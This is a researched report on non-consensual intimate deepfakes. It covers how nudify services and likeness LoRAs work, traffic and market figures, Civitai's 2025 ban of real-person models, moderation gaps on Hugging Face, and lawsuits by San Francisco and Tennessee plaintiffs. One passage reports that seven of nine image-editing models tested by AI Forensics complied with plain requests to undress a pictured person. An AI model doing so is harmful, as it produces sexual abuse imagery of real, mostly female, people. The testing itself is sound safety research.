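# Non-consensual intimate deepfakes, nudify apps and open image models

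## How AI undressing services work, and what Graphika found in 2023

Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, is sexual or nude imagery of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Some of it is real photographs leaked by a former partner or a thief. For synthetic NCII, a computer model generates a naked body and joins it to a real face, so the maker needs no real nude photograph. The easiest way to get a synthetic image is a nudify service, which is a website, app or chat bot that turns an ordinary picture of a clothed person into a fake nude within minutes, often for well under a dollar.

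The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 popular services and found that 19 specialised in undressing women. People no longer need to be famous to be targeted. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for such images. Of the 24,105 items they identified, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of the increase reflects the different source, since much of the earlier work covered a site that allowed only celebrities as targets.

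The problem surfaced in schools in 2023, when girls in at least nine countries learned that male classmates had turned their photos into nudes, according to Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said they had been the target of a deepfake nude as minors, the investigator Santiago Lakatos reported in Indicator in July 2025.

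Fake intimate images still harm the people they depict. Gibson and colleagues review research which found that victims of image-based abuse feel it in their own bodies, and that employers may turn away a woman if searching her name brings up fake sex videos. Some perpetrators use the images for extortion. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a wider effect, in which women withdraw from online life because they fear harassment. Perpetrators often intend the harm. For *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, read requests on 4chan and other platforms and found that the motives included control and public humiliation as well as sexual gratification. One user wanted pictures of a teacher to get her fired.

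### How the software makes a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large set of captioned pictures, step by step, until only static remains. A neural network learns to reverse this by estimating the noise in a picture, given its caption. After training, the program can start from pure static and a new caption, estimate the noise and subtract some of it many times over, and produce a picture of something that never happened.

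Inpainting applies the same process to one region of an existing picture. The program keeps everything outside a marked area and regenerates the inside, using the surroundings to match light, pose and skin tone. People use it to remove strangers from holiday photos. On a nudify service, the marked area is the clothing. The generated body is a guess based on the bodies in the training pictures and contains no information about the real person's body.

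A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers in a file. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of pictures, so that a general-purpose base model becomes good at one style, subject or face. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to do this with less computation. For a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all one million numbers. LoRA keeps those numbers fixed and learns two smaller tables, for example 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, whose product the program adds to the original. The two tables contain 20,000 numbers, 2% as many as the original, and fit in a small file that users can share separately from the base model.

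The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers. It loses that control if it releases the weights. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" (often called "open-source") model, run it at home, fine-tune it and remove any safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

These tools are used to make NCII in two main ways. A nudify service alters one uploaded photo, and its customer needs no skill. A likeness model is a fine-tune or LoRA trained on pictures of one person, and whoever has the file can generate any number of new images of that person, in scenes for which no original photo exists. Training one takes some technical confidence and more photos, although Cui and colleagues found that as few as 20 can be enough. The likeness models in circulation, many of them on hosting platforms such as Civitai,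 overwhelmingly depict famous women. Someone targeting a classmate with only a yearbook picture would use a nudify service. Graphika's figures cover only these services, not likeness models.

### Before Stable Diffusion

Before AI, people faked nudes by cutting faces out of magazines and taping them onto other bodies, and later by using Photoshop, where a convincing result depended on the editor's skill. Ding and colleagues date the start of the AI period to December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swap model to put women celebrities' faces into nude images. Reddit banned their forum in 2018. The face-swap tools of those years mostly relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect the fakes. Using these tools took expertise, so a small number of people made most of the material.

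DeepNude, an undressing program from 2019, let people make fake nude images without skill. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of more than 95,000 active users. The program could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. Automatic undressing software therefore already had many users three years before the arrival of the open diffusion models that investigators now blame for the trade.

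In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a capable text-to-image model, with weights that anyone could download. Operators who wanted to sell fake nudes could now adapt an existing generator instead of building one. Ding and colleagues report that people have since made tens of thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later open-weight model, for producing NCII, and that most of these variants depict women. Face-swap apps also remain available. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of them from the Apple and Google stores by hand and found that 109 could make sexual images of a real person without consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

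### What Graphika counted

In December 2023 Graphika, a company that maps online communities for businesses and public bodies, published *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), which identified 34 providers of nudify services. Journalists, academics and later San Francisco's City Attorney used its figures.

Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, estimated that the services' websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That month, 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services together had at least 1 million users. Lakatos also used data from Meltwater, a media-monitoring firm, to count posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to the services, which earn the poster free credits when somebody follows them. He found 1,280 in 2022 and over 32,100 in 2023 up to the time of writing.

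The report's most quoted statistic is a 2,408% increase in links, from 1,280 in 2022 to 32,100 in 2023, or about 25 times as many. This may understate the change in pace, because the accompanying chart stops at September. If the 2023 total does too, it covers only nine months, compared with twelve for 2022, and the monthly rate rose about 33-fold.

The 25-fold increase was in links advertising these services. Graphika did not count images or victims. Every service in the sample gave users credits for spreading links, and many of the posting accounts showed signs of automation, so a few spammers could have greatly increased the total. The way services were chosen also pushes the percentage up. Lakatos searched for links to providers identified in 2023, so a provider that opened that year would have had no links in 2022, and one that closed in 2022 might have been left out. The report also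 does not explain why its text describes links to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels while the chart caption refers to 72 providers.

The traffic figure is more reliable, though press coverage also simplified it. Fortune (2023) wrote that 24 million people had visited undressing websites, but the figure is an estimate of unique visitors, which may count someone more than once if they try two sites or use both a phone and a laptop. Visitors may also leave without making anything. Even after a generous allowance for these problems, the figure shows a mass audience for what had recently been a custom trade on niche forums.

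### Were open models the "primary driver"?

Graphika named the increasing capability and accessibility of open-source diffusion models as the "primary driver" of the growth. This is an analyst's assessment, with no stated level of confidence. The report gives evidence about traffic, marketing, payment and ease of use, but shows no test of which models the 34 providers ran.

Graphika argues that providers depend on open models, which let more of them produce photorealistic fakes cheaply and in bulk. It also argues that without these providers, customers would have to host, maintain and run their own models, which takes time and sometimes money.

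The claim about customers is better supported. Lakatos found that a newcomer could often start generating images within minutes of reaching a site, often for free. Even where people openly discuss free tools, most still seem to want someone else to do the work. 4chan users swap guides to open models, yet 43% of the posts ISD collected from one board asked another user to nudify a picture. Cui and colleagues likewise found that a small core of active producers supplied everyone else. If the claim is right, closing the services would reduce the number of abusers even though the model weights could still be downloaded.

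The evidence for the claim about providers is good but almost entirely circumstantial. The timing fits, since Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and the boom followed in 2023. Many of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined mention being built on open-source models, and ISD also describes the tools as typically built on Stable Diffusion or Flux. But site operators have an incentive to say whatever sells, and neither team generated images with the services, which would have been unethical because it meant giving pictures and money to abusers.

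The most direct measurement comes from 4chan images and videos, which Cui and colleagues ran through a commercial detector that also estimates which model produced them. It attributed just over 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. This is strong evidence that open models are useful for making NCII. It doesn't settle which models the paid services run, because the producers on 4chan have the skills to do without a paid service.

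Five of the 20 sites in Gibson and colleagues' sample sold access to their generator through a programming interface, so that buyers could offer it under their own brand. A new site may therefore run no model of its own, and many providers may depend on a few technical operations. The services of 2023 had also adopted referral schemes, influencer marketing and card payments, any of which could have brought in customers by itself. Cheap open models are probably the best explanation of why supply became so easy, but Graphika's evidence does not show that they mattered more than the other factors, so it does not support calling them the "primary" one. DeepNude in 2019 and the closed tool Grok in the winter of 2025–26 also showed that undressing tools do not strictly need open weights.

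### The trade since 2023

Gibson and colleagues did a walkthrough of 20 sites in July 2024. The mean price on the cheapest paid tier was $0.31 an image, with a range from $0.06 to $1.00. Nine sites offered to place the person in sexual scenes as well as remove their clothes. Only ten mentioned that the user should have the subject's consent, and none checked. Seventeen took cryptocurrency and eight took PayPal. Eight ran affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from each new customer, which partly explains the flood of links.

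Many of the sites rely on mainstream technology companies. Lakatos's July 2025 investigation for Indicator reviewed 85 sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let users sign in with a Google account. The investigation estimated that the group might be taking in up to $36 million a year. ISD's survey of 181 sites in March 2026 found that 104 used Cloudflare. Among 28 sites it examined closely, shared icons, addresses and contact details linked many to the same operators, some of whom ran several sites to reach different audiences and perhaps to have spares in case of a takedown. ISD sees no sign that the infrastructure companies know they are supporting these sites. That is charitable after several years of published investigations, though a company with millions of customers may well not know about any particular one.

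Graphika's March 2026 report, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), focused on promotion and, like the 2023 study, tested no services. The largest operation was a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or inauthentic, that posted more than 74,000 times for a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. That is more than twice the number of links Graphika found for all the providers in its 2023 study combined. Posts from a sample of the network's busiest accounts drew little or no engagement, which is another reason not to treat the volume of promotion as a measure of use.

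Advertising also overstates what is for sale. Meta ran more than 25,000 nudifier ads in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026), but some of the later ones appeared to come from scammers whose services never delivered a nude.

Part of the business has moved into phone apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores, and each company removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted them (*Dangerous by Design*). By the autumn, operators were disguising their apps. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of over 400 apps and websites posing as harmless tools, based on research by the non-profit AI Forensics. In one app the group examined, people who installed it directly from the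 store saw hairstyle and outfit editing, while those who arrived through a Meta ad could see a different interface that made sexual images. The group traced 444 app records, but only 27 of those apps were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September 2026 (林, 2026, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*).

The trade may well have grown since Graphika's count, but the available totals can't show by how much because they cover different sets of sites. ISD's 181 sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, 67% more than Graphika's 24 million. ISD compares the two figures and concludes that the market appears to have grown. Graphika counted visitors to 34 providers that it had identified as sellers of synthetic NCII. ISD searched more widely and included face-swap tools, video generators, clothes changers and general image editors if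 a reviewer confirmed that they could produce sexualised images of an uploaded person. Some of those visitors presumably came for something else. On the other hand, ISD had no traffic data for 21 of its sites, and neither total includes people who used only an app or a Telegram bot.

Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites are counted. Ten of the top nudifiers that Indicator tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. ISD's top ten received 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Growth can't plausibly explain a fivefold difference over so few months, so most of the gap must come from which sites each group included. Indicator's own data offers the closest to a like-for-like comparison, with its ten sites receiving 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier.

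## Civitai and the sharing of models that depict real people

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models, and until May 2025 it was the main public source of models that depict real people. It opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion came out. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million unique visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Most of the models it hosts are adapters, such as LoRAs, which are add-ons to other people's base models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers 231,252 models from the site, of which 221,304 were adapters.

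Civitai users post pictures, like and comment on one another's work, and tip creators in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at 1,000 to the dollar. They can also generate images on the site without downloading anything. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of posted images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, though the category apparently covers everything rated above all-ages, including pictures of people in revealing clothes.

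### The gap in the rules

Before the ban, Civitai allowed models of real people and pornographic models, but prohibited sexual pictures of real people. Its policy stated that everyone has a right to their own likeness, and anyone could ask the site to remove a model of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out, however, that the policy covered only what visitors could see on the site. One user could upload a LoRA of an actress with preview pictures of her fully dressed, and another could upload a fine-tune trained on pornography that depicted nobody in particular, without either breaking a rule. People who downloaded both could apply them to the same base model on their own computers and produce the pictures Civitai prohibited, which Civitai had no way to detect or prevent.

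Civitai could not close this gap by moderating images. It would have had to stop hosting one of the two kinds of model, and both were popular. One of the site's ten most downloaded adapters, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that referred to nudifying.

Civitai could screen uploads when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic pictures of minors. For models depicting adults, the site mostly waited for the person depicted to complain, which she could do only if she knew the model existed.

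### 404 Media's investigations in 2023

The technology publication 404 Media brought the practice to public attention with *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. Its reporters traced the supply chain from the Reddit forums where people scraped training pictures to the sites that profited from the results. They found thousands of pornographic models on Civitai, alongside models of specific celebrities, influencers and athletes. They also saw NCII made with these models on Civitai itself and on its Discord server, so the site was not enforcing even the rule it had. Hany Farid, an image-forensics expert at Berkeley, told them that the threat had spread from people with a large digital footprint to anyone with even a modest one.

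In the autumn of 2023 Civitai launched "bounties", which let a user publicly request a model or image and offer Buzz for the best entry. Many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* also reported at least one for a private person with no significant presence online. The skill needed to make a likeness model had given private people some protection, but a bounty let someone without that skill pay a stranger to make one from photos of an acquaintance. One influencer targeted by a bounty told 404 Media that she didn't know what she could do about it.

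In November 2023, 404 Media learned that Civitai had raised $5.1 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Facebook. The firm did not respond to questions. Civitai confirmed the investment in a press release minutes after a reporter asked about it, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*.

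404 Media next reported on the image generator on Civitai's own site, which ran on cloud servers managed by a supplier, OctoML. In leaked internal chats, OctoML executives said that some of the images the company was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". On 5 December, the day the story came out, Civitai added two safeguards to the generator. One steered the model away from drawing children whenever a prompt had a mature theme. The other blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. When reporters tested the block, it worked for two very famous singers, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

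OctoML went further, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. It first imposed a filter that blocked all nudity, then ended its contract with Civitai. Civitai encouraged its users to complain to OctoML and said it wanted a provider who "believes in the open source way". By that Saturday morning, Civitai had announced a potential replacement.

All these measures applied only to pictures generated through the site. They made no difference to anyone who had already downloaded the models.

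Civitai declined to comment on that story. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above". Wagner and Cetinic cite an earlier study that put the "not safe for work" share of images at 56% in October 2023. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Maier was counting models instead of images, or using a different scale.

### How many likeness models there were

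In the fullest count, Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's public data interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, or an average of about 430 each. Around 80% of the models were LoRAs. Wagner and Cetinic found a similar number, 33,804 adapters, by counting those with a "person of interest" flag, which marks a model of a real individual. These made up 15% of all adapters on the site.

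The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half uploaded only one. Tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500, so few people can have uploaded them for money. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. Over 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and at least one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people named in the likeness adapters. They discarded answers on which the language models disagreed, which left 8,243 individuals. This method works only for people with a public record, so it can't show how many private people were among the rest.

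Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand, using each one's name and description. The variants came from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general-purpose host for AI models. They left out models that few people had downloaded. Of the 2,083 likeness models they report (the rows of their table add up to 2,081), 96% depicted women. On Civitai, models of women accounted for 98.4% of the downloads in this group.

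None of this directly measures how much NCII people made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer a model's purpose from what its uploader wrote. Downloads are a poor guide to output, since one person may download hundreds of models without using them while another makes thousands of pictures with one. The paper discloses that Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, a developer of closed image models, during the research.

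The low share of sexual tags is weak evidence of innocent use, though. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders who wanted to keep a model online had good reason to omit such tags. Most of the models depicted women, which is evidence against innocent use. If people had mainly wanted the models for satire or fan art, we would expect many more of them to depict politicians and male actors.

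Evidence from the places where people post NCII is more direct. Cui and colleagues followed the links to models that users shared on the 4chan board they studied. Of the 4,216 working links, 1,451 led to models that their publishers described as "not safe for work", and 864 of those were LoRAs of a specific person. Nearly all of these LoRAs depicted famous women, and together they depicted 492 people. So people who make NCII share likeness models with one another for that purpose. Nobody knows what proportion of Civitai's 15 million downloads were used to make NCII.

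### What people asked for

Ghosh and colleagues studied the bounties, which show what people wanted and not just what uploaders chose to offer. They collected the 4,847 publicly listed bounties dated from October 2023 to January 2025. In 43% of them, at least one example picture was rated R or higher. The explicit share grew, and by September 2024 it had passed half of each week's new bounties. About 62% of the bounties were for a LoRA, which the requester and others could reuse, and 30% were for a finished image.

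The researchers found 323 requests for depictions of real people, just under 7% of the requests in this market. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 were for men. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit.

That last number understates the risk. The other 299 requests counted as safe because none of their example pictures was rated R or higher, even if the buyer asked for something sexual in the text. A LoRA made from ordinary photos of a woman's face is the same file whether or not the request was explicit, and the buyer can later combine it with a pornographic model. The count of explicit requests may also be too low. The language model that helped with the sorting would not process highly explicit pictures, so the researchers searched only the titles and descriptions of requests that contained them.

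Civitai's enforcement was weaker for explicit requests for real people, where it mattered most. The site put a notice on some requests for real people, stating that it permitted only work-safe images and telling the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. That sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but any explicit request for a real person already broke the rules and should have been removed.

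In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties requesting content that depicts real people. Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper. They do not distinguish old requests that Civitai had neglected to remove from new ones that got past its checks, though new ones would be a more serious failure.

The site also had no way to check consent. In three cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In another, users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the pictures were of their wife, who had no way to confirm or deny this.

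### The ban of May 2025

Payment companies brought about the change critics had asked for. Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, saying that "some things have to change in order to continue operating", 404 Media reported. Its card processor still decided to drop the site in May, with payments due to stop on the 23rd (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

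On 22 May Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocuous images as well as suggestive ones. Civitai said it had to remove this content to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily".

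The journalism probably contributed to the payment companies' unease. Still, Civitai had responded to 18 months of published evidence with filters, notices and a poorly enforced ban on bounties. The loss of card payments led it to remove the models within days.

### Where the models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but first gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Volunteers organised on Discord to save as many models as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that the volunteers had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The copies had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. Users relied on an index on another website.

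This was a large change for Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 likeness models in December 2024. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one excluded rarely used models and those without "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name.

It isn't clear whether the re-uploads broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a version of its policy that prohibits any content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. 404 Media quotes different wording, which bans sexual content created without consent, and found nothing that expressly forbade likeness models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

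No one seems to have measured how much NCII people made with likeness models before and after the ban, so its effect has to be inferred from indirect evidence. The copies on Hugging Face amount to at least about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and the true share may be higher because volunteers were still uploading when 404 Media counted. Many other users moved their models to a rival host. In July 2025 that host also restricted pornographic and celebrity models and, like Civitai, blamed payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

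Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence that the models survived. In the 4chan posts they collected in early 2026, almost all the "not safe for work" models that users shared came through a single archive site. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded, so someone who knows where to ask can still get them. The 63% is not the survival rate of deleted models, because the researchers counted only working links, which excluded any model that had vanished for good.

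The ban probably reduced casual use, because curious visitors lost a searchable catalogue of models depicting thousands of women and a generator that could run them in a browser. It must also have discouraged people from making new likeness models, since they had lost their largest audience. But it could not remove files already on people's computers, and the committed users who produce most of the NCII on 4chan are the most likely to have kept them.

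Civitai survived by splitting its business. It set up a standalone safe-for-work version where customers could again pay by card. In April 2026, it made its main address the safe-for-work site and moved all mature content to a separate one, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency.

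### Editing tools on Hugging Face

Likeness models have also become less necessary, since newer image-editing models need only one photograph and a written request. Hugging Face hosts many of these editing models and lets visitors run them free through "Spaces", demonstration pages that its users build. Unlike a downloaded LoRA, a Space runs on the platform, so Hugging Face could check its inputs and outputs.

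*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined moderation in the most-liked Spaces across 14 categories of generative task. The researchers used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of screening the output, and none screened the requests or uploaded pictures. The researchers also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces, giving each an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain request to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied, though the researchers made no attempt to get around safeguards.

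For the third test, the researchers built their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Another model classified 73% of these as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of the classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. These made up about 650 requests, or six in ten of all submissions, and 95% of the people in those pictures were women. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person.

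It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. A new, unmoderated Space will attract a disproportionate share of people who want to undress someone, because they have to look for a tool without filters, while people who want a background removed can use many mainstream products. Some users who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and so been counted twice. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. The result is good evidence that many visitors try to use these tools for abuse, but it can't be extended to Hugging Face's users as a whole.

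Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent. It gave AI Forensics some feedback before publication but did not answer numerous questions from WIRED about its moderation. Some pages promoting nudifying services disappeared after the magazine got in touch. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that Hugging Face still hosted dozens of models that named real people, more than a year after Civitai's ban.

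The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype, added in August 2026, that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce NCII. The researchers ran it and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could therefore look for these tools itself instead of waiting for reports.

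## The San Francisco lawsuit and the question of who is liable

In August 2024 David Chiu, the City Attorney of San Francisco, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the case began when two of his senior litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls targeted with deepfake nudes. He was surprised to learn that nobody had taken action against the sites before. A victim who wants to sue can almost never find out which site made the picture, but a city suing over the business as a whole does not have to link each picture to a site.

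### The complaint

According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties*, the 16 sites together drew over 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024. Its figures for individual sites add up to about 220 million. Five companies, registered in Florida, New Mexico, the United Kingdom and Estonia, and one person living in Estonia ran ten of the sites. The city did not know who ran the other six, so it sued their operators as "Doe" defendants, placeholders it could later replace with real names. Those six sites accounted for about 115 million visits, just over half the total.

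The city sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets a city attorney bring a civil suit over a business's breaches of other laws, including criminal ones. Against all the defendants, the city relied on four such laws:

- California Civil Code section 1708.86, on creating and intentionally disclosing sexually explicit images without consent
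- California Civil Code section 1708.85, on intentionally distributing images of intimate body parts without consent
- California Penal Code section 647(j)(4), which makes similar distribution a crime when the person is identifiable
- Title 15, section 6851 of the US Code, on knowingly or recklessly disclosing intimate images of identifiable people

The city alleged that nine of the sites would also make fake nude images from pictures of children, because their operators had not installed available technology for detecting minors. It accused the seven defendants behind those sites of also breaking California and federal laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

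The four laws on images of adults mainly concern disclosure or distribution, but a nudify site sends the picture back to the customer who ordered it, and the customer may never show it to anyone. The city argues that delivery to the customer is itself distribution, and that the operators also aid and abet whatever their customers do. It argues separately that the business is "unfair" because the harm greatly outweighs any benefit. The operators' advertising helps the city show that they knew what they were selling. Several promised to show "anyone" naked, and one presented its site as a way to get a woman's nudes without dating her. Many sites had terms requiring consent but accepted any picture.

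The city asked the court to close every site the defendants owned that could make these images and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. It also asked for an injunction that would cover companies that were not defendants. Domain registrars, web hosts, payment processors and sign-in providers would have to stop helping the sites operate once they were notified of it.

### What the city said about open models

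In paragraphs 30 to 35 of the complaint, the city alleged that people had fine-tuned open-source image models to make pornography and undress people in photos, and that the availability of these versions "spawned" the nudify sites. It added that earlier releases and their pornographic fine-tunes continue to circulate after a developer builds safeguards into a new release.

The point about earlier releases is true of any open-weight model. The claim about the sites' origin needs evidence, and the city cites Graphika's 2023 report for it, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm Graphika's view that open models drove the trade. The paragraphs about individual defendants detail prices, slogans and sign-in methods but don't identify the model behind any of the 16 sites.

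A trial might not settle the matter either. The city did not sue any model developer, and it could win without proving anything about Stable Diffusion, because none of the laws it cites depends on whether an operator used an open model, a closed one or its own software.

### What the suit has achieved

In March 2025 the city amended its complaint to name the owners of some of the "Doe" sites and add more sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports the first result, from that June. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, accepted a permanent injunction against operating any website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography and agreed to pay $100,000. That amount covers 40 violations at $2,500 each, while the two sites had received about 5.5 million visits in six months.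 Because the two sides agreed on the judgment, the court did not have to decide whether sending a fake nude to a paying customer counts as distributing it.

By then ten of the most-visited nudify sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Briver can account for only two of them. The city said some domain registrars and registries, the companies that control web addresses, had willingly helped take sites down. This cooperation may have done more than the settlement.

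By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 services. Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and was still trying to serve one more. Briver and one individual had settled. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three others. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", an increase of only one in eight months.

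Indicator's traffic figures and ISD's later count of working sites suggest the suit has not shrunk the trade much. Traffic might have grown faster without the suit, but no one has estimated by how much.

Chiu's suit can work against operators whose names are known and who have some reason to obey an American court. An Estonian company that ignores the case may lose by default and still never pay. Operators can also move to new sites. In May 2024, before the suit, one of the unidentified operators transferred its undressing feature to a new website and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same. The requested order against hosts and payment companies would address these problems better than fines, because an operator abroad may still need American suppliers. It would be less effective against a site that takes only cryptocurrency and uses foreign suppliers. Even if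 all 22 services closed permanently, the model weights would still be available to anyone who wanted to start another.

Chiu has since turned to the companies that distribute the tools. In July 2026 he sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). These were cease-and-desist letters, in which a lawyer demands that the recipient stop doing something and usually implies that a lawsuit may follow. They were not court orders, though the headline of Tate (2026), *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, makes them sound like it.

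### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

San Francisco sued the operators of nudify services but not model developers. In March 2026, three young women and girls from Tennessee instead sued a developer, bringing a federal class action in San José against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which developed the closed model Grok. They did not sue the operator of the app that they say a man or boy they knew had used to make the images.

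According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, an anonymous Instagram user told one plaintiff in December 2025 that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. She then saw a server on the chat platform Discord with images of at least 18 other girls, many from her school. Police arrested the suspect later that month. Investigators told the mother of another plaintiff that the suspect had used a phone app that ran on xAI's technology.

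The lawyers' case against xAI depends on Grok being closed. Because xAI has not released the weights, they infer that even a request typed into another company's app must go to xAI's servers, which make the picture and send it back. They therefore argue that xAI itself produced, possessed and distributed CSAM, and that the app was a "middleman" that paid for access. The complaint also describes a generated image as the model's own creation. The lawyers probably chose that wording in anticipation of a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

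There is little evidence for the claim about third-party apps. The complaint lists image and video platforms that xAI named as customers when it announced a programming interface for its image generator, Grok Imagine, on 28 January 2026. By then the suspect had been under arrest for about a month. If his app used Grok at all, it must have gained access some other way. The lawyers say only that the app was a licensee or "had otherwise purchased its access".

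The amended complaint of July 2026 makes the question harder. It adds Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. According to the NPR story *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Michigan Public, 2026), it also states that the app on the suspect's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March the lawyers had said that the app relied on Grok's. Both statements could be true, since an app can send different requests to different models. Although the police had the suspect's phone, it is still not publicly clear which model made which picture, and researchers who look at a nudify site from outside have much less evidence.

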